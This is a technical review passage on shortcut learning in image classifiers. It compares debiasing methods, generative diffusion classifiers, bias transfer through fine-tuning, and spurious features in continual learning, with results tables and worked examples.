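The table shows their results averaged over the nine datasets. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels. Mean group accuracy gives each group equal weight.

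| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Datasets where it had the best mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. When the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the cue, every method except CFKD improved mean group accuracy by less than three percentage points. On one version of the Camelyon17 tissue images, CFKD left mean group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because judging the edited tissue images requires a pathologist.

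CFKD's lead also depends on its teacher. The researchers used a network as the teacher instead of a human expert, and trained it on a version of the data with groups of equal size, which no other method had access to. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. Without independent replication, the results are good evidence that new minority images help, but weaker evidence about how CFKD ranks against the alternatives.

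The conditions were unfavourable to DFR. To give every method the same data, the researchers took its balanced set from the training images, which left 32 images on most datasets. They also fine-tuned the old last layer instead of fitting a new one. The networks already classified nearly all of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right, mean group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The researchers also applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, so it too had little loss to reduce.

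Choosing settings was unreliable because most validation sets had only two images from each minority group. On the follicle dataset, which had a larger validation set, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6% on the test set, while a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with labels from their heatmap clusters, the results usually got worse. RR-ClArC's accuracy on smiling faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, and on four datasets the clusters were too poor to use. Delzer and Bender corrected only one trained network per dataset, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

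### Classifying with a diffusion model

All of the remedies so far keep a discriminative classifier. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues instead classify images with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, the model receives a picture mixed with random noise, together with the picture's label, and learns to predict the noise. If x is the image and ε the noise, the mixture at noise level t is

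x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The loss is the squared difference between the true and the predicted noise. To classify a new image, the method compares these errors under each label:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. For every possible label, have the model predict the noise on the assumption that this label is correct, and measure the squared error.
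3. Repeat with many random noises and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

This works because the error is linked to the probability of the image under a label. Leaving aside constants,

log p(x | y) ≈ −average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the model's prediction. A correct label helps the model to predict what lies under the noise, so the errors are smaller. If the labels are equally common, the label with the smallest error is also the most probable one by Bayes' rule.

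A discriminative network can reach a low loss on an image of a waterbird by recognising only the water. A diffusion model must also learn what waterbirds look like, because its loss includes the pixels of the bird, which it cannot predict from the water alone. It also continues to receive a training signal after it can identify the right label. In an experiment on online comments, Li and colleagues found that the gradients from majority examples soon shrank towards zero in a discriminative model but not in a generative one.

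A generative classifier can learn the core features and still base its answer on the shortcut. If a generative and a discriminative classifier both fitted the training distribution perfectly, they would assign the same probabilities to the labels, by Bayes' rule. In the cow-and-camel example, both would call a cow on sand a camel. Any advantage of the generative classifier must therefore come from what imperfect models learn from limited data.

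### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch and chose their settings using only data like the training data. Without group labels, DFR reduces to balancing the classes. For each dataset, the table shows accuracy on an i.i.d. test and then on the harder test. For CivilComments, a set of online comments, the researchers classified with a generative language model instead of a diffusion model.

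| Test | ERM | JTT | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, i.i.d. | 88.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, i.i.d. | 92.4% | 91.9% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, i.i.d. | 95.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
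| FMoW satellite images, i.i.d. | 51.1% | 52.1% | 39.3% | 62.8% |
| FMoW, later years, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments, i.i.d. | 90.6% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy on every harder test, by widely varying margins. On CelebA it led class balancing by half a point, which is too little to rank the two. On CivilComments its i.i.d. accuracy was almost 11 points lower than ERM's. Its lead on Camelyon17 was large, but results on that benchmark vary a lot between training runs, and Li and colleagues call their own results there noisy.

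The Waterbirds result needs the most careful interpretation, because the generative classifier was also much better on the i.i.d. test. It lay on the same trend line as the discriminative models, so it had no effective robustness on this dataset. It was more accurate than the trend predicted on CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon17.

Part of the Waterbirds gain also came from outside data. The diffusion model worked on images compressed by a network that had already been trained on other pictures. When the researchers replaced that network with a simple statistical compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above 32.2%. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

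Size does not seem to explain the generative classifiers' advantage. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues compared training objectives using language models of the same design and size. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with a discriminative objective and 61.4% with the generative one. When the discriminative model was also trained to predict the text without being given the label, its accuracy was 35.4%, so modelling the input is not enough unless the classification itself is generative.

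Earlier work by some of the same researchers found signs of effective robustness in diffusion classifiers trained on ImageNet. Other researchers found that large pre-trained generative models rely more on shape than discriminative models do, although Li and colleagues caution that the additional training data could explain this.

### When each approach has the advantage

To find out when a generative classifier should win, Li and colleagues studied artificial data with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has a core feature drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. It also has a spurious feature of size B whose sign matches the label 90% of the time, and about 1,000 noise features. The discriminative method was logistic regression. The generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a normal distribution with its own mean μ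 but a shared covariance matrix Σ. LDA gives the features the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

With σ = 0.15, the core feature almost always predicts the correct label. LDA and logistic regression had similar i.i.d. accuracy, but LDA was equally accurate on majority and minority examples. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to do the same.

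The formula helps explain this. With unlimited data, the core feature's weight is 2/σ², or 88.9. The spurious feature has means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B² within each class, so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or 4.44/B. Multiplying that weight by the feature's size, B, gives a contribution of 4.44, so a large shortcut contributes no more than a small one. The typical evidence from the core feature is 20 times as strong.

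With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test because it treats the spurious feature as normally distributed, although that feature takes only two values. At this σ, the core feature's weight is only 5.56 and LDA gives the spurious feature a contribution of 4.44, so LDA would misclassify about 37% of minority examples even with unlimited data. Logistic regression would give the spurious feature a contribution of ln 9, or 2.20, and misclassify about 16%.

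The researchers then varied B and the amount of noise, with 32 training examples. When there was a lot of noise, logistic regression memorised it, and LDA did better on both tests. When there was little noise, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression often did better on the i.i.d. test and LDA on the o.o.d. test. Li and colleagues use their benchmark results to match Waterbirds and FMoW to the high-noise case, and CelebA and CivilComments to the intermediate one. The analysis suggests that generative classifiers suit tasks with a very consistent core feature, but it doesn't help a developer identify such tasks in advance, because nobody knows how to measure σ, B or the noise in real photographs beforehand.

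### Practical limits of generative classifiers

Developers rarely train image classifiers from scratch, so the comparison with ERM leaves out the common alternative of starting from a pre-trained network. On CelebA, Li and colleagues also tried a discriminative ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, which did better than the networks trained from scratch but did not match the generative classifier's effective robustness. However, Kirichenko and colleagues, using pre-trained networks and DFR, reached worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 79.4% and 69.4% for the generative classifier, though they also had group labels for their validation data. The evidence therefore favours DFR when a developer has a suitable pre-trained network and a small balanced set, while the generative approach is more interesting when nobody knows the cue.

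The main obstacle is the amount of computation each prediction takes, which Li and colleagues call impractically high. A ResNet classifies an image in one pass, while the diffusion model used 200 passes per image, one for each of 100 random noises under each of two labels. For FMoW, which has 62 classes, it used 100 passes per class and another 400 for each of the five most likely classes, or 8,200 passes per satellite image.

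## Checking whether a shortcut passes from one training task to the next

The remedies covered so far assume that a developer trains a classifier once, on all the data. Many developers instead take a network that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task, or keep training one network as new data arrive. A shortcut learned in one stage of training can persist in the next, even when it does not predict the labels in the new data.

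Researchers test whether a shortcut passes between tasks by training two networks on the same sequence of tasks. They correlate a cue with the labels of a single task in the first network's training data, but never in the control network's. If the first network relies more on the cue in the remaining tasks than the control does, the shortcut has spread.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

The simplest sequence is pre-training on a large source dataset, such as ImageNet, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller target dataset. Some developers retrain only the last layer, while others retrain all the layers.

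In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and pre-trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other datasets that didn't contain the square. When they added the square to test pictures, it turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than in networks pre-trained on clean pictures. The effect was smaller when all the layers could change during adaptation, and in that case other network designs were more resistant than ResNet-18. Marking a small share of the pre-training pictures was enough to cause the problem, and marking more didn't consistently make it worse.

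A linear classifier shows why such a cue can survive. If y is 0 or 1 and σ turns the score w·x into a probability, a training step of size η on image x changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w − η (σ(w·x) − y) x

The change in the weights is a multiple of the input x. If no target picture contains the square, the input for the square is always 0, so its weight never changes during fine-tuning. But in a deep network the same weights are used for many features, so training on pictures without the square can still weaken the response to it.

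Target data that contradict the cue should work better. Salman and colleagues tested this by adding the square at random to target pictures of every class. Training on these pictures removed the model's reliance on the square when all the layers could change, but only reduced it when just the last layer could.

Gender, a more natural cue, was harder to remove. The researchers pre-trained a network to tell young faces from old ones on 4,000 young women, 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then fine-tuned it on new pictures with 2,500 faces in each of these groups. The network remained more sensitive to gender than one pre-trained on balanced faces, even when fine-tuning updated all its layers.

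Pre-training on ImageNet also passes on cues that nobody planted. Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over test images from CIFAR-10, which has no fence class. In ImageNet, the pattern indicates the class "chainlink fence". The pattern shifted many predictions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet to a single CIFAR-10 class, but it did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

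### How much the fine-tuning data can correct

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 to recognise gender, so that its features would respond strongly to gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 other CelebA attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the network reports an attribute that is absent.

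The network pre-trained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but not for the other seven attributes. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or was harder to learn than gender. With more data, the difference between the gender network and a control disappeared, at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

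They also tested whether changing the fine-tuning data could reduce bias in a network pre-trained with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The table shows the results when this share was higher in the fine-tuning data, either because the researchers used different pictures or because they reweighted the existing ones. The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

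| Women's share of fine-tuning faces with eyebags | AUC, different pictures | Gap, different pictures | AUC, reweighted pictures | Gap, reweighted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

A shift of ten percentage points removed up to two fifths of the gap and reduced AUC very little. However, with a share of 20%, the network also learns from the fine-tuning data to associate eyebags with men. The table therefore shows how far a developer can reduce the total bias, but not how much of that bias came from pre-training.

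The two studies agree that fine-tuned networks can inherit shortcuts, but differ mainly on how easily a developer can remove them. Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because Salman's team froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square shortcut, which disappeared when the square was placed at random and all the layers could change, but not the bias in the young and old faces, which survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. That bias may have survived because the source and target tasks were identical, so the network had already learned to predict age from gender. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender but had never used it to predict eyebags.

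Later results also suggest that developers should test a network after fine-tuning it on balanced data, instead of assuming that the data have corrected it. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a method for removing biases by fine-tuning, found that full fine-tuning on a balanced dataset gave inconsistent results. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), networks pre-trained on synthetic images with the real data's demographic skew did worse than those pre-trained on balanced synthetic images at every amount of fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that developers widely use models such as CLIP with most of the network frozen.

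Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a shortcut if the new data contain the same cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray classifier that used the annotation text in the corner of the image. After all its layers were fine-tuned, the classifier still used the text on 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. In the fine-tuning data, the text was still correlated with how common the disease was at each institution, so nothing in training penalised its use.

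### Measuring transfer between tasks

In continual learning a shortcut can spread in two directions. In forward transfer, a shortcut from an earlier task affects a later one. In backward transfer, a shortcut from a later task changes how the model classifies images from an earlier one. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured both in three settings:

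- **Split CIFAR-100S** is the task-incremental setting. It divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes. The cue is colour. In each task, five classes have mostly colour pictures in training and five have mostly greyscale ones.
- **CelebA** is the domain-incremental setting. Each task is to tell young faces from old ones, and the tasks differ in another attribute, such as whether the mouth is slightly open. The cue is gender.
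- **Split ImageNet-100** is the class-incremental setting, with 100 ImageNet classes in ten tasks. The cue is random noise in many of the training pictures of one class per task. An earlier version of the study, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), used the watermark that networks associate with cartons.

For colour and gender, the researchers set the cue's strength with a skew α, the share of a class's training pictures that have the version of the cue usual for that class. The seven bias levels run from 0 (α = 0.5, where the cue carries no information) to 6 (α = 0.99). At level 6, a CelebA task has 4,950 young women, 4,950 old men, 50 young men and 50 old women. The noise cue also has seven levels, but its skew starts at 0.01 because the other classes have noise in 1% of their pictures.

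Their main measure is the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR). For each test image xᵢ with label yᵢ, they make a copy xᵢ* in which only the cue has changed, for instance from colour to greyscale. For a model h, the rate is

BMR(h) = |{i : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ and h(xᵢ*) ≠ yᵢ}| / |{i : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ}|

If a model classifies 700 of 1,000 pictures correctly and gets 84 of those wrong once the cue has changed, its BMR is 84/700, or 12%. Salman and colleagues used the same measure for the yellow square. The rate is rarely zero even without a shortcut, because colour can genuinely help a model recognise an orange, for example. The evidence for transfer is therefore the difference between the model's BMR and that of a control model.

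Changing only a person's gender in a photograph is difficult, so for CelebA the researchers used the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA). This is the accuracy gap between men and women within each class, averaged over the classes. If the gap is 40 points for young faces and 20 for old ones, the DCA is 30.

### Forward and backward transfer

Each continual-learning method has a setting that trades stability against plasticity, such as the strength of a penalty on changing old weights or the number of stored examples. Shortcut transfer depends on this setting, so Lee and colleagues compared models with the same balance of stability and plasticity. They measured forgetting F, the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from its best value, and intransigence I, the average amount by which the method lags behind plain fine-tuning when it learns a task. The difference F − I measures the balance,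 with lower values indicating more stability and higher values more plasticity. For example, forgetting of 5 points and intransigence of 12 give F − I = −7, while forgetting of 30 and intransigence of 2 give 28. They rescaled F − I for each method to run from 0 to 100%.

To measure forward transfer, they trained models on a first task with bias level 0 or 6 and then on a second task with level 0. With plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, the BMR on the second task was 10.72% after an unbiased first task and 11.53% after a biased one. That difference is small, but it was larger for every continual-learning method they tested, and it mostly grew as the method gave more weight to stability. These methods protect what the network learned from the first task, including its response to colour. Accuracy on the second task was similar whether or not the first task was biased, so lower accuracy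 doesn't explain the higher BMR.

Backward transfer showed the opposite pattern. When the first task was unbiased and the second biased, reliance on the cue in the first task rose most with plain fine-tuning, and for each method it rose more at settings that favoured plasticity. Training on the second task changes layers that the first task also uses. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, had forward transfer but no backward transfer, because later training cannot change its answers on earlier tasks.

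A developer therefore can't avoid both kinds of transfer by adjusting this setting alone. More stability protects earlier tasks from a new shortcut but preserves an old one, while more plasticity does the reverse. Both kinds of transfer also occurred at bias level 2, and both were stronger when the task being tested also had some bias.

Lee and colleagues tested a more realistic cue, the continent shown in a satellite image (America or Asia). They trained models to tell recreational facilities from toll booths in images from 2010 and then in images from 2016–2017. The results followed the same pattern in both directions.

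### Two exceptions

The 2023 version of the study reports two cases where transfer seemed absent. With plain fine-tuning on CelebA, the gender gap in the second task was the same whether or not the first task was biased. Lee and colleagues conclude that models forget some kinds of bias more easily than others. CelebA results are also the hardest of the three settings to interpret, because in the 2024 experiments the accuracy differences there followed a pattern similar to the bias differences, though the accuracy differences were smaller.

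The other exception was backward transfer of the watermark on Split ImageNet-100. The researchers trained on a first task without cartons, then on a second task with or without them. Adding the watermark to pictures from the first task caused almost the same number of errors in both cases. The table shows how the wrong answers were distributed in this test and in the matching test of forward transfer, where the first task was the one with or without cartons and the pictures came from the second. All figures are percentages of the pictures that the model classified correctly without the watermark.

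| Wrong answer after adding the watermark | Forward test, cartons in first task | Forward test, no cartons | Backward test, cartons in second task | Backward test, no cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | 4.0% | – | 5.7% | – |
| Other class from the first task | 4.5% | 7.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Other class from the second task | 7.7% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| Total (BMR) | 16.3% | 13.8% | 29.4% | 29.4% |

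Class-incremental models tend to favour their newest classes, because old examples are scarce in later training. In the backward test, the watermark made the model less certain about the old classes, and most of its errors went to new ones with or without cartons, so the total hid the effect of the carton class. The nine other new classes received 2.4% each on average, while "carton" received 5.7%. That suggests some backward transfer, but the evidence is much weaker than in the forward test, where "carton" received eight times as many errors as the average for the other classes in its task.

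In the 2024 version, the researchers replaced the watermark with noise and found backward transfer in the class-incremental setting as well. In that setting, models trained with plain fine-tuning assigned every first-task picture to a class from the second task. This left no correct answers from which to compute a BMR, so the researchers plotted it as 0%. A low BMR is therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracy.

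### Longer sequences

A shortcut can persist from one task to a later one even when the tasks in between are unbiased. In a sequence of ten tasks on Split CIFAR-100S, a strong bias in the first task usually raised the BMR on the tenth, although the other nine tasks were unbiased. A bias in the last task also affected the first.

Shortcuts can also accumulate across tasks. Lee and colleagues trained models on five tasks with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises departures from the earlier model's outputs. They varied how many of the first four tasks had a bias of level 4 and kept the fifth unbiased. BMR on the fifth task rose with the number of biased tasks.

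Different cues can also accumulate. On CelebA, age was linked to gender in the first task and to smiling in the second, and in most cases the model then relied more on both cues in an unbiased third task. For two of the three methods, smiling had the largest effect at settings between stability and plasticity, probably because a very stable model learns little from the second task, including its shortcut, while a very plastic one forgets the shortcut during the third.

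### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

These experiments compare two histories of training, but a developer usually has only one. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose a comparison that needs only a second network trained from scratch on the newest task. They call it the Einstellung Rigidity Index (ERI), after the psychologists' term for a habit that keeps people from seeing a better solution. It consists of three numbers, all computed on the classes that have the suspected cue:

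- **Adaptation delay (AD)** is the number of passes through the new data that the continual model needs to reach a chosen accuracy, minus the number that the scratch model needs. It is negative if the continual model learns faster.
- **Performance deficit (PD)** is the scratch model's final accuracy minus the continual model's. It is negative if the continual model ends up more accurate.
- **Relative suboptimal feature reliance (SFR)** compares how much each model loses when the cue is covered. If Δ is a model's accuracy with the cue minus its accuracy with the cue covered, then SFR = Δ(continual) − Δ(scratch).

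Suppose the scratch model takes 20 passes to reach the threshold and scores 80% with the cue and 70% without it. The continual model takes 8 passes and scores 85% and 60%. Then AD is −12, PD is −5 points and SFR is 25 − 10 = 15 points. The continual model seems better on ordinary tests but depends more on the cue, the pattern Gu and Shi treat as a warning.

The experiment tested the index on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 first learned eight broad categories without any planted cue, then four new ones. Every picture in two of the new categories had a 4-by-4-pixel magenta patch in the top left corner. In the masked test, a black square covered the patch. The experiment compared plain fine-tuning with four continual-learning methods. EWC penalises changes to important weights, and DER++ replays stored examples together with the model's earlier outputs. GPM avoids updates that would disturb earlier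 tasks, and DGR replays generated imitations of old data.

| Method | With patch | Patch masked | PD, points | SFR, points | New categories without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 62.8% | 60.8% | – | – | 70.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.0% | 69.5% | 2.8 | −11.5 | 79.3% |
| EWC | 60.6% | 69.1% | 2.2 | −10.5 | 80.4% |
| DER++ | 60.1% | 67.6% | 2.7 | −9.5 | 79.6% |
| GPM | 60.2% | 69.4% | 2.6 | −11.2 | 79.2% |
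| DGR | 38.1% | 50.2% | 24.7 | −14.1 | 73.0% |

The continual models were less accurate on pictures with the patch than on those with the black square. DER++, for example, scored 60.1% with the patch and 67.6% with the square. The scratch model was the only one that did better with the patch, and only slightly. Gu and Shi suggest that earlier training had steered the continual models towards more meaningful features. That could explain why they didn't use the patch, but not why it lowered their accuracy when every training picture in those categories had one.

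The paper reports its results inconsistently. Its table, abstract and conclusion give a positive performance deficit, but part of the results section gives a deficit of −0.11 and concludes that the continual models did better than the scratch model. The accuracies support the table, since the scratch model reached 62.8% and DER++ reached 60.1%, a deficit of 2.7 points. The paper also says that masking helped all the models, but the scratch model's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%.

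The adaptation delays are also sensitive to small fluctuations and to the choice of threshold. At the main threshold of 60%, all the continual models except DGR learned faster than the scratch model, and DGR never reached the threshold. But the final accuracy of the other continual models was only 60.0–60.6%, so a small fluctuation could change when, or whether, a model crossed the threshold. At other thresholds the scratch model was sometimes faster.

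The design of the test limits its conclusions even more. Two classes shared a patch, so a model that used only the patch could separate them from the other classes but would have to guess between the two, and would be right half the time. The first stage contained no patch, so the experiment tested whether earlier training makes a network more or less susceptible to a new cue, not whether a shortcut passes from one task to the next. Testing transfer would require a cue that identifies a single class and is already present in the first stage.

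### What to record when updating a model

Standard tests of continual learning do not check whether a model relies on spurious features, as *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) points out. Developers therefore have to plan for this before they update a model, because afterwards they may no longer have the old weights or data. A useful record includes:

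- the old weights, and a fixed test set for every earlier task, with the suspected cue labelled and with edited copies where the cue can be changed;
- how often each cue agrees with the label in the new data and in each earlier dataset;
- which layers were frozen, how strong any penalty was and how many old examples were replayed, since these settings influence the direction of transfer;
- accuracy in each group and BMR for every task, before and after the update, together with the classes that received the wrong answers;
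- the same results for a network trained from scratch on the new data, which help to separate an inherited shortcut from one that the new data taught.

Recording the answer to each test image, as well as the totals, is also useful. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes that once all the layers of a pre-trained network can change, it may start to misclassify images it previously got right. Individual answers also make small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old and new models both classify the same 900 images correctly, and changing the cue causes 45 errors in the old model and 63 in the new one. If these results came from two separate sets of images, the rise from 5% to 7% would be only about 1.8 standard errors. But if the record shows that 30 images became sensitive to the cue and 12 stopped being so, the net change of 18 is about 2.8 standard errors (18/√42).

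Correcting a shortcut also updates the model, so it needs the same tests on every earlier task. In *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023), Lee, Jung and Moon reduced a colour bias in the second of two tasks, but the model's accuracy on the first task then fell significantly.

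## Why training on tasks in sequence can create shortcuts that joint training avoids

Training on tasks in sequence can also create a shortcut that would not work on the tasks' combined data. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, gives the example of a task in which all the cars are red and all the bikes are white, followed by tasks with cars and bikes of other colours. Colour separates the classes perfectly in the first task but not across the whole sequence. Lesort calls this kind of cue a local spurious feature.

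An ordinary spurious feature fails because the test data differ from the training data. A local spurious feature can fail even when the test data have the same mixture as the whole training sequence, because the model never sees that mixture at once. Testing on images from the current task can't reveal the problem, since colour predicts the label there too. To detect it, the developer would need images from later tasks, which don't exist yet.

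Joint training removes the colour shortcut only if the same colour goes with different classes in the two tasks. Suppose the first task has red cars and white bikes, and the second has white cars and red bikes in the same numbers. A rule based on colour can then classify 100% of the images correctly within each task but only 50% overall, so a network trained on both tasks together has to learn shape. If the second task has blue cars and green bikes, a jointly trained network can still solve both tasks by learning which class goes with each of the four colours.

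In class-incremental learning, a feature can stop identifying a class even though the class itself has not changed. A network that first learns to tell cats from cars can rely on fur, but fur no longer identifies a cat once a later task adds dogs.

### How penalties on changing weights preserve such features

EWC's penalty on changing important weights compares each weight θᵢ with its old value θᵢ*:

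loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in weight i alters the model's predictions on the old task. Lesort points out that the weights behind a spurious feature are assigned high importance because the model uses them.

Suppose one hidden unit responds to colour and another to shape, and after the first task their weights in the final score are 2 and 0.1. Changing a unit's incoming weights changes the score in proportion to that unit's weight in the score, and the Fisher information depends on the square of this change. If the inputs have the same scale, the penalty therefore protects the colour unit's incoming weights (2/0.1)², or 400, times as strongly as the shape unit's. The network can still learn shape in the second task, but shape then has to outweigh a response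 to colour that the penalty preserves.

Some forgetting can therefore improve the final model. A network that separates the red cars from the white bikes by colour, with a margin of 5, has a loss of 0.007 on them. A network that uses only shape, with a margin of 2, has a loss of 0.13 on the same images, about 19 times as much, but it also works on cars of other colours. Many methods assume that any rise in the loss on earlier tasks is harmful, and a method that forbids any such rise would prevent the network from switching from colour to shape. Lesort mentions resetting some of the weights as one way to escape a poor solution and learn a better one from newer data.

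### Coloured squares that change with every task

Lesort built SpuriousCIFAR2 from CIFAR-10 to test continual learning when cues change. The model classifies images as either means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) or other animals. The training images contain a 2-by-2-pixel square at a random position, and its colour indicates the class. The colours change with each of the ten tasks, and the final test images have no squares.

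After a single task in which every image had a square, a network was almost perfect on new images with squares but close to chance on images without them. Over the ten tasks, the methods' average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a model trained on the same two classes without squares. Accuracy also varied sharply during training, and networks sometimes found a good solution and then lost it. Lesort therefore averaged the accuracies measured after each task instead of reporting only the last one.

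This gap of more than 26 points measures the harm done by the squares, not by training in sequence, because the better model had no squares in its training data. A network trained on all ten tasks together could also learn which colours go with which class, if no colour appears with both classes.

Lesort also tried methods designed for data from several environments, using 100 stored images per class to represent the earlier tasks. When every image had a square, group DRO did better than ordinary replay. So did spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores to counter gradient starvation, and IB-ERM, which limits the information in the learned features. IRM did badly, both alone and with the same limit added.

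When at most 75% of the images had a square, plain fine-tuning and ordinary replay did best. A network can't classify the other images by colour, so training on them still favours learning the objects themselves. The specialised methods received more tuning (about 100 trial runs each), so a lack of tuning doesn't explain their weaker results. However, Lesort tuned them on data from five environments that were all available at once, and the best settings for training in sequence may be different.

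Starting from a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 largely removed the problem, because the pre-trained features described objects and the squares were only noise. This approach requires trustworthy pre-training data in which the cue does not help with the task. Lesort warns that the squares are too simple to be a general robustness benchmark.

### A test in which the network cannot forget

In a second experiment, Lesort used ordinary images without planted cues, from CIFAR-10 and three collections of birds, flowers and pets. Lesort split each collection into five tasks with different classes and trained a linear classifier for each task on the outputs of a frozen, pre-trained network. Each classifier was also frozen after its task, so forgetting was impossible.

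Lesort then tested the same weights in two ways. In the first test, the model was given the task each image came from and chose only among that task's classes. In the second, it chose among the classes of all five tasks. Accuracy was much lower in the second test, although the weights learned for each task had not changed since training on that task ended.

Choosing among more classes is harder in any case, so Lesort compared the drop in accuracy with that of a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest and does not select features that separate particular classes. The nearest-mean classifier's accuracy fell much less. Lesort also removed differences in the size of the original classifiers' weights and in their constant terms, and got similar results. Lesort concludes that the classifiers had selected local spurious features, and that good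 pre-trained features do not prevent this.

The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy can drop without forgetting, but weaker evidence of shortcuts. Each classifier's training loss depended only on the differences between scores within its own task, so training did not make scores comparable between tasks. The control for weight size and constant terms may remove only part of this mismatch between tasks. Lesort also didn't identify or remove any cue that the classifiers were using.

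*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the features a network learns. When a network trains on parts of a dataset separately, it cannot learn relationships between examples in different parts. To rule out forgetting, the study uses an ensemble that preserves the network's features from the end of each training phase. It concludes that training on the parts separately still leaves the features deficient, and that methods aiming to match joint training must compensate for this. The deficit may be missing features rather than reliance on wrong ones.

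### One true rule and three confounders

A direct test of sequential training needs tasks that each offer a shortcut on their own but whose combined data favour the core feature. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset, called ConCon. It contains computer-generated pictures of four solid objects, which vary in shape, size, material and colour. The network must label each picture positive or negative.

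The data follow these rules:

1. **The true rule.** A picture is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube. This is the same in every task.
2. **A confounder for each task.** Busch and colleagues use this word for a spurious feature. In the first task, every positive picture also contains a blue object and no negative picture does. In the second task the confounder is a metal object, and in the third a large one. Within each task, the confounder therefore predicts the label as well as the true rule does.
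3. **The disjoint version.** A confounder never appears outside its own task. Every positive picture contains exactly one of the three confounders, and every negative picture contains none.
4. **The strict version.** The confounders of other tasks can appear in any picture. A negative picture in the blue task has no blue object, but may well contain a metal cylinder or a large cube.

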